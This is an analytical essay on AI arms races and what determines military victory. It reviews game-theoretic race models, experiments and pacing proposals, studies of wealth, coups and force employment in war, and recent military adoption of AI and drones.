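*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

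A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning is then just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as

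s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to undercut it. That level is Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap and e is the enmity between them, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it loses and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it cuts its own precautions enough to win, so it doesn't do so. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 from losing and nearly 0.4 from cutting its precautions to win, so it would cut them.

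So a lead does increase safety, but not by much in this example, where the chance of disaster is still 60%. Friendlier relations would help as much as a longer lead. Doubling the gap to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8, and so would halving the enmity to 0.25.

More competitors raise the chance of disaster because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If every team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is again 0.5, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams, three in four with three teams and five in six with five. With two teams, the chance falls to one in two if neither knows its own capability or the other's, because neither can tell that the race is close.

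These percentages depend on simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that each team chooses its safety level once, that the team with the best score always wins, that a disaster hurts everyone equally and that only the winner's precautions matter. They also assume that the race ends when a team wins, whereas the top place in AI has changed hands 17 times and the race has continued. Nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into a value of Δ, or American feelings about China into a value of e. The model does show that the follower limits the leader's caution, even if the leader would like to be perfectly safe.

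### Luck, secrecy and worse disasters

The better team does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If state 1's k is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 98% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 assumption that the best score always wins.

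More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few precautions does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works. On that view, a race to build larger models of a familiar kind is more dangerous than a race to find a new kind.

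Luck also changes what happens when rivals know how far apart they are. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one may drop their precautions to win. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so a race is usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. If that applies to AI, public benchmark scores may make the race somewhat safer, but not when the top two models score within a point of each other and everyone believes the winner takes all.

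A leader that doesn't know it is ahead cannot use its lead for safety. The American scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany might catch up, which encouraged them to put speed before safety. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

A larger lead may even be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up. But between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a wider gap raises the risk. This reverses the 2013 finding that a wider gap always lets the leader be more careful. The difference matters for American policy because chip controls may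 both widen the gap and increase hostility.

The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the harm to the public from losing control of a superintelligence can exceed the value of winning safely. A selfish government might then prefer a moratorium because even a victory would carry too much risk, but only if it believed in the danger.

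### Do leaders slow down?

In 2023, when OpenAI had the longest lead on record, it was planning to build an AI system that could do safety research, and it promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured. According to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, OpenAI did not keep the promise, and it disbanded the project's team in 2024. One case doesn't prove that leaders never invest in safety, but a year-long lead was evidently not enough to make OpenAI keep its promise.

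*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when ahead or behind. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

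Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and cautious people did not play more safely than others. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected both higher risk and personal caution to make players more careful. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if they were behind or if their opponent had just chosen it. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful.

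Nobody predicted these patterns in advance, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The effect of being ahead appeared only among players whose last choice had been Safe, and it was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Taking risks made players faster, and winners had usually taken more risks than losers, so a race tends to put its less careful players in the lead. The setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides.

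In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. Endorsing a slowdown is also easier than holding back a model while a rival releases one.

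Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a flat-out race. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

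Under the "pacing" strategy, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower races the whole time, so the leader is spending its lead on safety, and it can do so alone. Once the firms are level, both have to hold back, and each needs to believe that the other will.

Whether two competing firms hold back depends on the risk. If it is low, both race. If it is high, holding back is the only stable outcome. In between, either can happen, and firms that expect a race will race. Faster safety research makes holding back easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research nearly keeps up with a racing firm.

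The model also gives the level of risk at which both firms would be better off pacing together than racing together. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and let G be the annual growth in each firm's profits when both race. Pacing is better for both when the effective annual risk of disaster from racing is above

(1 − g) × G

If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold for slowing down is a 10% risk per year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much danger a purely selfish company might accept. The firms count only their own lost profits, so anyone who also cared about the rest of the world would want to slow down at a much lower risk.

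Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can break a pause and build a larger lead before its rival notices. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to pause. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress openness about the systems companies run internally, which release dates and public benchmarks do not reveal.

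## Do richer and better-armed states win their wars?

So far there have been too few contests over AI to measure how often the leader gets its way. The record of wars is much longer, and political scientists have used it to test whether the side with more resources usually wins.

Researchers choose an indicator of power, such as economic output, and count how often the side that had more of it at the start of a war won. If the indicator had nothing to do with winning, that side would win about half the time.

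Counting wins and losses takes judgement. Decety, in *Fighting on Quicksand*, starts with 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, from the Correlates of War project, a standard dataset in the field. He drops 18 because neither side clearly won. These include France's intervention in Mexico in the 1860s and its war with Turkey after the First World War. France failed to achieve its aims in both, so the count omits two failures by a great power. Decety also counts each state separately, which gives 274 results, so a world war with many participants counts far more than a war between two neighbours.

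### The composite indicator

Many researchers measure power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC, which also comes from the Correlates of War project. It has six components:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military expenditure

For each component, researchers work out a state's share of the world total in a given year. The state's CINC score is the average of the six shares:

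CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Suppose a state has 20% of the world's people, 10% of its city dwellers, 5% of its iron and steel production, 6% of its energy consumption, 12% of its soldiers and 7% of its military spending. The six shares average 10%, so its score is 0.10.

Three of the six components count people, and none directly measures how good a state's weapons are or how well its soldiers use them. Steel and energy, which represent industry, were a reasonable guide to who could build battleships in 1910, but they don't directly measure a country's ability to design the best computer chips.

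### Better than a coin

Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military affairs, wrote in *Military Power* (2004) that the standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. Michael Beckley's figures in *The Power of Nations* (2018) are more favourable. Beckley checked how often the side that was ahead won in 54 wars and 276 international disputes from 1816 to 2010, using three indicators in turn, including gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

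| Indicator | Wars won by the side with more | Disputes won by the side with more |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% | 70% |

The side with the higher CINC score won about 38 of the 54 wars and lost about 16. Random guessing would do that well only about once in 500 attempts, so Biddle's claim is too strong for the wars in Beckley's sample. It may hold up better for the intense land warfare he mainly studied, where he thinks doctrine and tactics matter more than resources.

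The third indicator's lead in percentage terms amounts to only four or five wars in nearly two centuries. It predicted about 42 winners correctly, compared with 38 for CINC and 37 for GDP. That lead over CINC could easily be luck. Suppose the two indicators differed on just four wars and the third indicator was right about all of them. Guessing by coin flip would do as well once in 16 attempts. If they differed on more wars, the evidence is weaker still. The lead would also disappear if historians changed their minds about who won two of the wars that the third indicator got right and CINC got wrong.

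The third indicator also does better on the disputes, with about 17 more correct picks out of 276. That makes the improvement more believable, but the percentages alone cannot establish that this indicator is the best. The case for it has to rest mostly on the reasons for using it.

### Why gross size misleads

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and Britain and France defeated it again in the Second, from 1856 to 1860. China had far more people than Britain, and the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its GDP in 1820 was about six times Britain's. Anyone who judged power by total output would have expected China to win.

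But most of what China produced went to feeding and clothing the people who produced it, which left little for warships and guns. The government also had to keep order across a huge territory, and during the Second Opium War it was fighting a civil war against the Taiping rebels.

Beckley therefore distinguishes gross resources, meaning everything a state has, from net resources, meaning what remains after it has paid to produce its output, support its people and keep itself secure. Nobody has records of all these costs going back to 1816. As a rough substitute, he multiplies GDP by GDP per person. If N is the population, this comes to

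GDP × (GDP / N) = GDP² / N

A larger population raises a state's CINC score but lowers its score in this formula. If two countries have the same GDP and one has four times as many people, the more populous one scores a quarter as much.

The formula only partly explains the outcome of the Opium Wars. On Maddison's estimates, it cuts China's advantage in 1820 from about six to one to about two to one, and puts Britain ahead by about three to one by 1870. Britain overtook China on this measure between those dates, quite possibly after winning the first war. Britain also had steamships that could fight their way up Chinese rivers, an advantage that measures of national income do not capture.

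The same difference between gross and net matters in AI. A country's total number of chips is a poor measure of how many are free to train a new frontier model, because some of them are serving existing customers.

### Wealth, democracy and corruption

Rich states tend to be well armed, and many are democracies, so counting winners by one indicator at a time can't separate the effects of these advantages. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer, 2013) uses a statistical model to estimate how much each one changes a state's chance of victory while holding the other two constant. Military capabilities helped most, followed by wealth and then democracy. States with greater military capabilities also fought shorter wars.

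This supports the common-sense view that the stronger side usually wins, and it is consistent with Beckley's view that wealth matters in addition to size. The result for democracy is fragile, because there have been so few wars between states that a single country can change it. Henderson and Bayer found that whether democracies have an advantage outside the West as well as within it depends on whether Israel is counted as Western.

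Decety's study suggests that corruption is one reason resources fail to become military strength. More corrupt states were less likely to win their wars and tended to suffer a higher ratio of combat losses. He measured corruption on an index from 0 to 1 that covers both petty bribery and corruption at the top of government. He used each state's score from the year before fighting began, to avoid mistaking an effect of the war for a cause of its result.

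Corruption can also inflate measures of a state's military strength. Decety cites research showing that more corrupt countries tend to spend a larger share of their income on their armed forces, and an estimate that kickbacks double the cost of Russian military purchases. CINC includes military expenditure, so Kitchen's warning about spending figures applies to it too.

It is hard to know how much of the effect comes from corruption itself. Corrupt states often also have weak courts, poor schools and little trust between citizens, and these problems may make their armies lose even without corruption. Decety acknowledges that researchers can barely separate the causes of corruption from its consequences.

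Historians can also study single battles, which are far more numerous than wars. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that having more troops remained crucial throughout. Leadership, morale and surprise also continued to matter as weapons improved, a result the paper contrasts with then-recent writing that emphasised technology. But the study covers only who won each battle, and a state can win most of its battles and still lose the war, as the United States did in Vietnam.

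### When the weak side wins

Vastly stronger states lose wars more often than we would expect if resources usually decided the outcome. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Arreguín-Toft studied 200 asymmetric conflicts between 1800 and 2003 and found that the weak side won 28.5% of them.

He measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the strong side's score to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and the halved score must still be at least five times its enemy's, so the unadjusted ratio must be at least ten to one. Because he multiplies two numbers, a state can reach that ratio with only about 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times as many troops.

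The stronger side also won a smaller share of wars over time. Arreguín-Toft gives percentages for each half-century, and readers can work out the number of wars from them.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the strong side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 30 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 28 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 21 | 48.8% |

These add up to 198 wars. The other two are the wars that began in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2000, which Arreguín-Toft left out of the breakdown because the new period had hardly started. His overall percentage is correct only if he counted both as victories for the strong side. That may have seemed reasonable in 2005, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, so a war counted as a victory after a successful invasion may have to be reclassified many years later.

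Arreguín-Toft considers several explanations for the decline, and asks whether each accounts for both why the strong lose and why their defeats became more common. European armies may have won so often before 1850 because only they had modern artillery, firearms and ocean-going navies. They would then have lost this advantage as weapons spread. He thinks the spread of weapons explains the trend better than it explains why the strong lose at all. Another explanation is that the weak win because they care more, since they may be fighting for survival while their enemy is not. This explains individual defeats well, but not why they became more common after 1950.

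In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) reported that the interaction between the two sides' strategies best predicts who wins. The strong side can attack the enemy's army or use brutality to break the population's will to resist. The weak side can meet the attack head-on or fight as guerrillas. He expects the strong side to win when both fight the same way, as when army meets army, because its extra resources then count directly. The weak side does best when the approaches differ, as when guerrillas avoid an army that is looking for a decisive battle.

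Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson suggest in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) that modern equipment may itself contribute to these defeats. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that governments with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Soldiers who drive through villages in armoured vehicles talk to residents less than soldiers who walk through and buy food there. They learn much less as a result, so they find it harder to tell an insurgent from a farmer, and when they punish the wrong person they make new enemies.

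Armies became more mechanised in the same century that nationalism spread and the superpowers armed each other's opponents, so the effect of the vehicles is hard to isolate. Lyall and Wilson took some of these other causes into account, and found that foreign support for insurgents also made governments more likely to lose. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004 that differed in how mechanised they were. The comparison makes their explanation more credible, though the divisions were in different places.

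### The wars that never happen

All of these studies share a selection problem. Researchers count the wars that states chose to fight, and states choose partly by guessing who would win. A weak state that expects to lose will usually give in, unless something offsets its weakness, such as mountains, a powerful ally or an unusual willingness to suffer.

Suppose strong states make demands of 100 weak ones. Eighty see no hope of winning and concede. The other 20 have some hidden advantage and fight, and the strong states win 12 of those wars. Someone who studied only the wars would report that strong states win 60% of the time, although they got what they wanted in 92 of the 100 cases.

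A strong state's record can also make strength look more useful than it is, because the state may choose not to fight countries it expects to have trouble with. The defeats it might have suffered then never enter the data. Decety cites research showing that states that start wars win more often than the states they attack, and that democracies tend to start wars they think they can win.

Beckley's data on disputes help a little, because they include confrontations that ended before a war began. But a state can give way before there is any dispute to record, and nobody has a list of the demands that governments considered making and then dropped.

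Selection may also explain part of Arreguín-Toft's trend. By 1950 the European empires had long since conquered the easiest places, and the wars that remained may have been the hard ones. In that case, strong states could have lost more often even if strength remained just as useful.

### Technology without size

We can learn little from most of these figures about a state that is ahead only in technology. Most of the indicators combine decades of population growth, industry and spending, and they show that having much more of all three improves a state's chances of winning. A country with a six-month AI lead might have a larger or smaller economy than its rival.

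GDP per person comes closest to measuring technology, since rich countries usually have better machines. But they also have healthier recruits, better schools and more reliable tax collectors, and any of these advantages could explain the third indicator's extra correct predictions.

Arreguín-Toft treats technology as a multiplier of power. If a state has half its enemy's population and half as many soldiers, its score is a quarter of the enemy's, so its technology would have to make it four times as effective to match the enemy. Nobody knows how to calculate that multiplier before a war.

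Control of the air is a more direct test because it depends heavily on advanced equipment. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) examines conventional wars between 1932 and 2003 and records which side, if either, controlled the air during the decisive battle. The side with control was significantly more likely to win both the battle and the war, and control of the air predicted victory better than other well-known factors.

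This is good evidence that such an advantage can matter a great deal once a state has it. But a state has to fight for control of the air, which takes trained pilots, fuel and money as well as good aircraft. Owning the best fighter on the first day of the war is only one of these requirements, and the one most like having the best AI model.

The value of a technology also depends on the enemy. Armoured vehicles may improve an army's chances against another army but, if Lyall and Wilson are right, reduce them against guerrillas. An average over both kinds of war could show no effect.

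## Why do some armed forces turn technology into victory when others cannot?

Stephen Biddle doubts that wealth and weapons predict victory. He puts more weight on force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which armed forces use their people and weapons. In *Military Power* he argues that by 1914 firepower had become so deadly that massed soldiers crossing open ground were unlikely to survive. By 1918 armies had worked out how to keep fighting and moving under that fire, using methods Biddle calls the modern system.

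### The modern system

Some of its elements concern small units:

- **Cover and concealment.** Soldiers dig in or move behind hills, walls and trees, so that the enemy cannot see them or cannot hit them.
- **Dispersion.** They spread out, so that one shell kills two or three people instead of thirty.
- **Suppression.** Some of them fire at the enemy to keep heads down while others move.
- **Small-unit manoeuvre.** Each group chooses its own route, because the best cover changes every few metres and a colonel at headquarters cannot see it.
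- **Combined arms.** Infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another. Infantry can find a missile team hiding in a wood, and a tank can destroy the machine gun that has pinned the infantry down.

Others concern whole armies:

- **Depth.** The defender holds several positions, one behind another, so that an attacker who breaks the first has not yet broken through.
- **Reserves.** The defender keeps some forces back and sends them wherever the main attack comes.
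- **Differential concentration.** The attacker masses forces at one chosen point and accepts weakness elsewhere.

The system reduces the effect of better weapons because a weapon can destroy only what its users can find and hit. In an invented example, a gun destroys half of the vehicles its crew can see, and an improved version destroys 90%. If an army leaves all 100 of its vehicles in view, it loses 50 to the old gun and 90 to the new one. If it hides 90 of them, it loses five to the old gun and nine to the new one, so the improvement destroys only four more vehicles instead of 40.

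Biddle concludes that new weapons have widened the gap between armies that use the system and those that don't, but have changed surprisingly little when both sides use it. Extra soldiers also help less than one might expect, because an exposed army can lose them before they reach the enemy.

The system is hard to learn because sergeants have to know what to do when no officer is in sight, and scattered units are difficult to coordinate. Defence in depth may also mean letting the enemy take some ground at first, which a government may refuse to do if its citizens live there.

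Iraq did not fight this way in 1991. Before the Gulf War, academics, officers and government analysts told the US Congress how many American casualties to expect. Most forecasts were more than ten times too high, and even the closest was more than double the actual number. The United States suffered fewer than three casualties for every hundred it inflicted.

Better equipment is the obvious explanation. Beckley (2010) reports in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* that American tank rounds penetrated Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72 tanks from as far away as 3,700 metres, while Iraqi rounds often failed to damage an American tank even from within 500 metres.

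Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that this technology was so devastating because the Iraqis made mistakes. Many crews piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a tank round, and it showed American gunners where to aim. Forward posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. US Marines also lost few people despite having older tanks and some lightly armoured vehicles, but they mostly faced weaker units than the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops.

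A single lopsided war cannot show how much each side's skill and equipment contributed to the outcome. In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested Biddle's theory on a set of decisive battles. Forces that used the modern system won more of these battles, as Biddle would expect, but use of the system predicted the winner no better than older explanations did.

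Their test may be a little hard on Biddle, because it counts only who won and leaves out what the losing side achieved. China won its 1979 campaign around Lang Son in Vietnam, but the Vietnamese fought so well that China decided not to go on to Hanoi.

### Rulers who fear their own officers

Rulers' fear of coups is a better explanation than ignorance for why many armies fight without the modern system, since any army can read about it. A commander who can move troops quickly without waiting for orders can also use them to overthrow the government, so some rulers do not want capable officers.

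In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, Talmadge (2016) compares how armies prepare for conventional war with how rulers guard against coups.

| Practice | To win a conventional war | To prevent a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise on merit | Officers rise through loyalty, and success in battle can end a career |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, with different kinds of unit together | Limited, with few units at a time and little live fire |
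| Command | One clear chain, with many decisions left to the field | Decisions at the top, with frequent changes of commander |
| Information | Units share what they know and report bad news | Officers talk to one another less, are watched, and hide bad news |

An army run to prevent coups can hardly use the modern system. Its small units are not allowed to choose their own routes, its tanks and infantry have rarely trained together, and its generals learn too late that the enemy has taken a position.

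Talmadge expects rulers to put coup prevention first even when they face a dangerous foreign enemy. A war usually gives a government time to adjust, while a coup can remove it in a day. Earlier research by James Quinlivan suggested that rulers who fear a coup would train their officers well, because expert officers understand how risky a coup is. Talmadge argues that these rulers often train their officers poorly instead.

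Some rulers also build a second armed force to protect them from the first. Powell (2017) reviews studies which find that such measures make coups less likely and also substantially weaken the armed forces. Talmadge cites work by Erica De Bruin which finds that rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail but not less frequent.

These choices vary among dictatorships as well as between dictatorships and democracies. A one-party state with settled rules for choosing its next leader may have little to fear from its officers. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq. Talmadge places North Vietnam with Israel and the United States among countries whose armies came close to the ideal for conventional war.

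Iraq is a useful case because its army changed during a single war. In 1980, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Iraq had organised its armed forces to reduce the danger of a coup, and they could not win. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, finds that they fought much better later in the Iran-Iraq War, after Saddam Hussein reassessed the threats he faced and changed all four practices. Iraq's culture and form of government changed far less in those eight years, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement. But Iraq's foreign help and use of chemical weapons may account for some of it.

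Stalin's purges had a similar effect on the Soviet army. In the war with Finland in the winter of 1939–40, the army suffered more than five casualties for each one it inflicted. After Germany became the greater threat to his rule, Stalin moved towards the practices that suit conventional war. Talmadge reports that his army improved, helped by Allied aid.

Statistical evidence on this subject used to rely on counting coups, which can be misleading. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, point out that neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so counting coups would make them look the same. But American officers accepted that they should stay out of politics, while Saddam had removed anyone who might have been able to overthrow him.

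Narang and Talmadge answered 13 questions about each country at war, such as whether an intelligence service spied on the army. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* summarises the results. Armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose as other armies, and those heavily involved in governing were nearly three times as likely. Ideological training and paramilitary forces made no significant difference. This suggests that a ruler does more damage by choosing bad officers than by keeping paramilitary forces. The study controlled for material strength and type of government, but a ruler who dismisses good officers may also make other bad decisions that contribute to defeat.

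Jason Lyall looks at how states treat ordinary soldiers. For *Divided Armies* (2020), he collected data on 250 conventional wars since 1800 and scored how each state had treated the ethnic groups in its army before the war. A group scores 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if the state discriminates against them, and 1 if it represses them violently. If p is a group's share of the army and t is its score, the army's inequality is

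p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + p₃t₃ + …

If 30% of an army's soldiers come from a group that faces discrimination and the rest are full citizens, the total is 0.15. If the state represses that group, the total is 0.3.

Lyall finds that more unequal armies suffer worse casualty ratios and more mass desertion, and are more likely to post troops behind their own lines to shoot soldiers who retreat. Inequality also makes the modern system harder to use, since a commander who expects soldiers to run away will not send them into the woods in small groups. Unequal states may also be poor or badly run, which could explain some of these results, so Lyall compares pairs of otherwise similar armies to reduce this problem.

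### The case for wealth

Beckley thinks many explanations of military success attribute the effects of wealth to politics and culture, because rich states also tend to have better schools and fewer coups.

To test this, he reused data on 381 battles since 1900 that Biddle and Long (2004) had assembled for *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*. Of these battles, 223 had enough information for the 2004 paper's main analysis. Both studies measure performance by the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. An attacker with a low ratio is fighting well, whether or not its country wins the war.

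Biddle and Long first confirmed that democracies seemed to fight better. They then accounted for schooling, recent coups and culture, using each country's main religion as a rough guide to its culture. Countries with more schooling, no recent coups and a Western culture tended to fight better, and these factors together explained the democracies' apparent advantage. With them accounted for, democracy's own effect on performance was negative.

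When Beckley added income per person to the same calculation, schooling and the two cultural differences that had mattered most no longer had statistically significant effects. The harmful effect of democracy, which Biddle and Long had already found, roughly doubled. Coups still hurt performance, so wealth did not replace every political explanation.

The effect of income is large. Let g be the attacker's share of the two countries' combined income per person. In Beckley's main result,

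log(attacker's casualties / defender's casualties) = −1.89 × g + other factors

If the two countries are equally rich, g is 0.5, and if the attacker is three times as rich, g is 0.75. This increase in g lowers the right-hand side by 0.25 × 1.89, or about 0.47. Assuming natural logarithms, the richer attacker suffers about 38% fewer casualties for each one it inflicts than an attacker as rich as its opponent.

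Beckley thinks wealth makes armed forces more effective by improving their equipment and skill, and that a poor state cannot simply buy either. In the mid-1930s Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but it entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft. The engines of the Soviet T-62 tank reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the Soviet army kept many of its weapons in storage and its soldiers practised with them less. Beckley also found that spending per soldier had no statistically significant effect once he had allowed for income and the other factors.

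Civilian industry can also help directly. In 1973 Israel used milk trucks to carry ammunition across the Suez Canal.

The result for culture depends on how one measures development. When Beckley used energy consumption or steel production per person instead of income, development lost its significant effect, and the cultural differences became significant again. Biddle and Long had warned against reading much into those differences. One difference came entirely from American battles against Japan and North Korea, and the other from Israel's battles against Arab forces. Those countries differed in many ways besides religion and income, and it is hard to tell from the data which factors mattered.

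The battles are also an unrepresentative sample. They come from 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the twentieth century, and about 85% of them involve the United States, Israel or Germany. A 1984 review of 159 entries in the original data judged two-thirds of them wrong. The US Army later revised the data, and Biddle and Long corrected them further, but they acknowledge that errors probably remain. But Beckley found the same link between income and performance in a separate set of two-country wars from 1898 to 1987, which makes that part of his argument stronger than his claims about culture.

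Biddle and Beckley both think that skill matters and that a count of tanks and soldiers is a poor guide to military power. They mainly disagree about where skill comes from, and so about which countries will have it. If Beckley is right, China's army should improve as the country grows richer, but if politics and culture matter independently of wealth, a richer China might still waste some of its new equipment.

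### Cheap weapons and difficult changes

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz uses his adoption-capacity theory to predict who will make good use of an invention, based on how much each unit costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. If an invention is expensive but fits existing habits, he expects rich, established powers to adopt it first. If it is cheap but requires a new way of working, a newer or more flexible force may gain more from it. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few will manage to adopt it, and those that do may keep their advantage for a long time.

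Aircraft carriers are expensive and change how a navy fights. A navy needs the ship, the aircraft, the escorts, trained pilots and deck crews, and admirals willing to plan battles around aircraft instead of guns. Britain built the first true carrier, but many of its admirals saw carriers mainly as scouts and support for battleships, and the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft for most of the interwar period. By 1941 the United States and Japan had overtaken Britain. Most other countries never built a strong carrier force, and some looked for cheaper ways to threaten carriers, such as submarines.

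Beckley notes that Germany needed only three years to build its own version of HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's revolutionary battleship of 1906. Copying has probably become harder since then. Many modern weapons depend on satellites, sensors and command networks, so a country gains much less by copying the weapon alone.

### How armies have adopted AI

AI can be cheap in Horowitz's sense, because copying software costs almost nothing and companies develop much of it for civilian customers. Frontier models are extremely expensive to develop, but an army can rent one or download an open-weight model. His theory therefore implies that many armed forces will get useful AI, and that those most willing to change how they work will gain the most.

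Ukraine has no frontier AI developer, yet it uses AI in weapons at the front. In one important and fairly simple use, software keeps a small drone on course towards its target when jamming breaks the radio link with its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew needs four drones to score three hits, instead of 20. The figures don't come from a controlled trial, so better crews or easier targets may explain part of the rise. The software runs on a small onboard computer, and a six-month lead in large language models would do little to improve it.

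Ukraine has also reorganised its forces around drones, creating a separate branch for them in 2024. By 2025, units were earning points for strikes they could confirm on video and spending them on equipment in an online market. Soldiers at the front could therefore choose some of their own weapons, and manufacturers could quickly learn which ones worked. This is the kind of local decision-making and information sharing that, in Talmadge's account, helps an army fight. But the points may encourage crews to attack targets that are easy to film instead of the ones that matter most.

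Russia found a way around jamming that needs no AI. Some of its drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signals, and Ukraine has adopted the same method. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it gives both sides some of the benefit of autonomous guidance.

Drones are also a hard test for the modern system, because their cameras can find soldiers who are invisible from the ground. Biddle argued in 2023 that the war in Ukraine still looked much like earlier wars, with heavy losses for exposed troops and much lighter losses for those who used cover well. Drones have since become far more common, and soldiers near the front often move in groups of two or three. Biddle would advise this kind of dispersion, but such small groups struggle to gather enough strength for a breakthrough.

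The United States has the leading models and far more money, but it has struggled to field large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons. Its Replicator programme, begun in 2023, aimed to deliver thousands by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. In July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, tried to remove some of the obstacles by letting more commanders buy small drones themselves and telling the armed forces to treat the drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft. If officers had been slow to use drones because they feared having to account for every one they lost, treating them as consumable may help more than a better drone would.

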